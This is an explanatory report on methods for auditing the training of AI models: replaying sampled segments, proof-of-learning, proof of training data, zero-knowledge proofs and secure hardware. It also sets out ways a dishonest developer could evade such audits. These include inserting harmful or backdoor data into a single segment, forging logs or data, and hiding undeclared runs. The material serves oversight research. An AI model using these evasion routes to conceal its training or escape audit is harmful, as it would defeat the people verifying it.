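An assessor inside an AI company may receive training data, checkpoints and logs, but still has to trust that they belong to the run that produced the model. Retraining the model would confirm this, but would take as much compute as the original run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training claim by repeating only part of the run. Some designs do this without showing the auditor the data or the weights.

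### Repeating parts of a run

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe such a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It has five steps:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the data and the settings and record a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the original changes.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hashes every step.
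3. After training, the developer combines these hashes into one and gives it to the auditor. Any later change to the record would no longer match.
4. Only then does the auditor choose, at random, which parts of the run to check.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoint before each chosen part and the data used in it. The auditor reruns that part and compares the result with the record.

A developer who knew in advance which parts the auditor would check could train honestly on those parts alone. *OVIG* (2026) therefore selects the parts with public random numbers that become available only after the developer has submitted the record. Besides the weights, the checkpoints have to contain the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, because otherwise the auditor's rerun would diverge from the original.

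Suppose the run consists of N segments, each ending in a checkpoint, and m of them are false. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance that k checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

With 10 false segments in 1,000, checking 100 finds at least one about 63% of the time, and checking 300 does so about 95% of the time. The reruns take roughly 10% and 30% of the original compute. (The formula allows the auditor to draw the same segment twice. Without repeats, the chances are 65% and 97%.)

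Sampling is much less effective when only one segment is false, because 300 checks would find it only 30% of the time. This case matters for safety because a developer could secretly add harmful data to one segment and train honestly from there on. Every later segment would pass, since each follows correctly from the checkpoint before it.

For a short fine-tune, the auditor may not need to sample. The earlier 70-billion-parameter example took 29 H100-hours, so repeating the whole run would cost about $59. Sampling is mainly useful for pretraining and long post-training runs.

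Real audits can require more computation than the formula suggests. Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three falsehoods in the record. Their verifier drew ten steps at random and rejected the eighth one it checked, where the size of the weight update was zero in the record but 0.085 in the rerun. By then it had rerun 34 steps, some of them more than once, because it had to start each check from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time.

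They also tried focusing most of the checks on steps where the reported errors or weight updates were unusual. When the planted fault was a changed learning rate, this cut the median audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the number of faults. When the fault was skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. The reductions are optimistic because the researchers used their knowledge of where the faults were to set the number of checks. The developer also writes the reports that guide the search, so random selection is the safer default.

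### Proof-of-learning and proof of training data

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of rerunning logged segments. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to check the work of hired computers. Chips introduce small numerical errors, so the verifier accepts a segment if the rerun ends close enough to the logged weights. They argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

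In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that this argument was wrong because false logs could pass with much less computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the method's robustness and its use on large models as unsolved.

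Another group of attacks, known as data forging, looks less serious than it first did. A developer replaces part of the logged data with other examples that would have produced nearly the same weight update, so that it can deny having used the originals. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors left by known forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise, so a verifier who sets the error threshold close to that noise would catch them. Better forging methods may exist, though the researchers suspect that an exact forgery is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

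Proof-of-learning also guards against the wrong opponent for a safety audit, someone who wants to avoid the cost of training. A company that wants to hide what it trained on has already paid for the training and might willingly spend more to hide the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The developer has to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced the model, and the check should hold against any cheating that is computationally feasible.

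Their main safeguard ties the random seed to the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, r is a random number chosen by the developer, and ∘ means joining end to end. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example gives a new seed and an unrelated order, so a developer cannot finish training and then find a harmless-looking dataset that would produce the same checkpoints.

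Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test that needs no retraining. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. For each example d and checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In an honest record, M is highest at the checkpoint right after the example's segment. Testing 1% of the data in every segment adds about 1.3% to the run's compute. On a model with 124 million parameters, this test detected a record spliced together from two different runs. It could also detect when the developer had left out part of the declared data, even when only 5% was missing.

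The test cannot find data that the developer added in secret, because the verifier does not have those examples to test. Rerunning a segment reveals additions, but a random check would probably miss a modest amount in a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore cannot find planted backdoors, which may need only a few examples.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for safety training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so nobody can set the data in advance. An auditor could still rerun a weight update from logged answers and scores, but the developer would have more freedom to invent a log that fits.

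### Why two chips give different numbers

The same training run gives slightly different weights on different chips, so a rerun segment may not match the original exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms, which can differ between chips. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, while 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

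Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and each design combines the partial sums in its own way. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short multiplication whose exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. Over thousands of training steps, such differences make the weights produced on different processors grow further apart.

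The auditor can allow for this by accepting small discrepancies. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each type of operation, which lets the developer train at full speed. However, any tolerance leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat, and other researchers have tried to get rid of the discrepancies.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer calculates at higher precision, rounds the results and logs the rounding direction wherever another chip might round the other way. An auditor who followed the log got identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The logs are bulky, at around 20 megabytes per step for the larger model.

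In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, but can prove to a third party where the developer went wrong. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons will find the disputed segment, and the third party has to rerun only that segment.

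*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. Badash and colleagues leave the developer's training unchanged and imitate the developer's chip on an ordinary processor. They reproduced 100,000 small random matrix multiplications exactly, needing to know only which chip had done the original work. They have not yet done this for a whole model.

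The most complete demonstration so far is a small language model from Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can rerun any training step and get exactly the same bits, on hardware ranging from Nvidia processors to Apple computers. The team published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Since no volunteer could realistically repeat the whole run on one machine, they propose that many people each check a few steps.

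The run took 48 H100s nearly 28 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. Donaghy and colleagues report a slowdown of about five times compared with standard software, but their comparison leaves out the hashing. Their throughput figures imply a slowdown of 6.7 times with a hash at every step, as in the real run. Their compute budget also limited them to a tenth as much data as a comparable open model had used, and OPEN-1B scores lower on benchmarks as a result.

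A customer and a developer who use the same type of chip can avoid most of this overhead. Xia and colleagues used settings that make one type of chip produce identical results each time it runs the same computation, and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The settings and record-keeping made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

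### Proofs that keep the model secret

Rerunning a segment requires the developer to show somebody the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows mathematically that a calculation was carried out correctly and reveals nothing about the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning. The proof would fail if the developer used data from outside the approved set, skipped an update, changed a setting or exceeded a quota for some kind of data.

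Generating these proofs takes a lot of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters. The ESPG run on VibeThinker had 300 steps. Proving that many steps at the same rate would take about four and a half days, even for the image model, which has one three-hundredth as many parameters as VibeThinker.

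*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) still describes proofs of full training as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for language models. In its narrower method, the developer commits to the finished weights, then proves the model's loss on texts the auditor chooses. The computation needed does not depend on how long the model trained, and proving the operations the paper covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. This could help an auditor test a private model, but it does not show how the developer trained it.

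Proofs of inference are already slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) took about 13.9 hours to prove a random sample of the calculations behind one inference by Llama-2-70B. Nearly all of that time was spent redoing the calculation in whole numbers, which the proof required. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

Secure hardware is far faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a record of the software loaded at launch, and that the signature is verified through a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signature identifies the program but not the data, so for a useful training record, the program also has to hash the data and checkpoints and include the hashes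 in what is signed.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's secure mode slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% when it answers requests and has almost no effect on a 70-billion-parameter one. Companies can also train models in this mode, but training moves far more data between chips, so these figures may not apply.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the most widely available secure hardware is in ordinary processors, which are often too slow to train a large model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company fine-tunes on its usual chips and commits to hashes, and a secure processor later reruns randomly chosen parts of the training. The weights never leave the company's control, so this design might suit developers like Anthropic and OpenAI better than handing checkpoints to an outsider.

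| Approach | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on matching chips (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters, 300 steps of fine-tuning | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion |
| Rerun on almost any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion, all of pretraining | Training about 5 times slower, or 6.7 with hashing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (2024 system) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step |
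| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |
| Secure graphics processors (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 70 billion, answering requests only | Close to zero |

None of these tests involved a leading company's model or a reinforcement learning run. Rerunning parts of a fine-tune on the company's own chips looks closest to practical use. Checking a tenth of a post-training run as long as Tülu 3's would take about 730 GPU-hours and cost about $1,460, if the company had trained with repeatable settings from the start.

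### What a valid proof leaves out

Each of these methods covers only one run. A developer could train 20 models, publish the safest and supply a valid proof for it without disclosing the other 19. Choi and colleagues included the random number r in their formula so that developers could run several experiments with different seeds. Xia and colleagues state that passing their audit does not establish how much compute the provider used.

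OPEN-1B's developers were very open about their work, but the hashes they published cover only the final training run. Their report describes earlier runs that became unstable, including one in which the gradients (the values used to update the weights) grew steadily from about step 25,000. They changed the method and trained again. Readers know about the earlier runs only because Donaghy and colleagues described them.

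A proof of training also cannot show that the resulting behaviour is safe. A developer that openly declares a harmful dataset and trains on it as promised will pass the audit, and Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what their system is meant to catch. For VibeThinker, a proof could confirm that the ESPG run lasted 300 steps and used 30 requests, but not that its AI grader judged the answers correctly.

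The methods are more useful for supporting other audits. A proof of training data would make it much harder for a dishonest company to give auditors a cleaned-up dataset, though small additions might still go undetected.

### Logging every chip

To find undisclosed tuning runs, an auditor would need a record of everything the developer's chips did. In principle, secure hardware could sign an entry for each job, giving the program, the time and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The auditor could then look for training jobs the developer had not declared.

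A log of total chip use would be too coarse to reveal secret fine-tuning, so the log would have to list every job, however small. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A secret pretraining run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at 2.8 million chip-hours, would be obvious. But if the declared jobs accounted for all but 0.1% of the hours, the remaining 7,200 would be enough for about 240 runs of the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning example.

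Even with a complete list of runs, the auditor would have to work out which ones were attempts at the published result, because a large company runs many experiments. Matching the hash of the starting checkpoint would help. So would records of the safety tests that the company ran on each new model, because they show which candidates it was comparing.

Several parties would have to be trustworthy. The chip manufacturer controls the keys, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the key from even one processor would destroy the guarantee. Someone must check that the list of chips is complete, since a developer could rent others from a cloud company or use older ones that cannot sign anything. An independent expert would have to inspect the logging program, because a signature shows only that this program was loaded. Whoever reads the log would also learn a great deal about the company's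 research plans.

A simpler version could start without new hardware. The company would register each tuning run before starting it, and an assessor working inside the company would compare the register with the job records that its computing clusters already keep. This would rely on the company not to alter those records or run jobs elsewhere, so it would not stop deliberate cheating, but it would catch the more common problem of runs left out by oversight.
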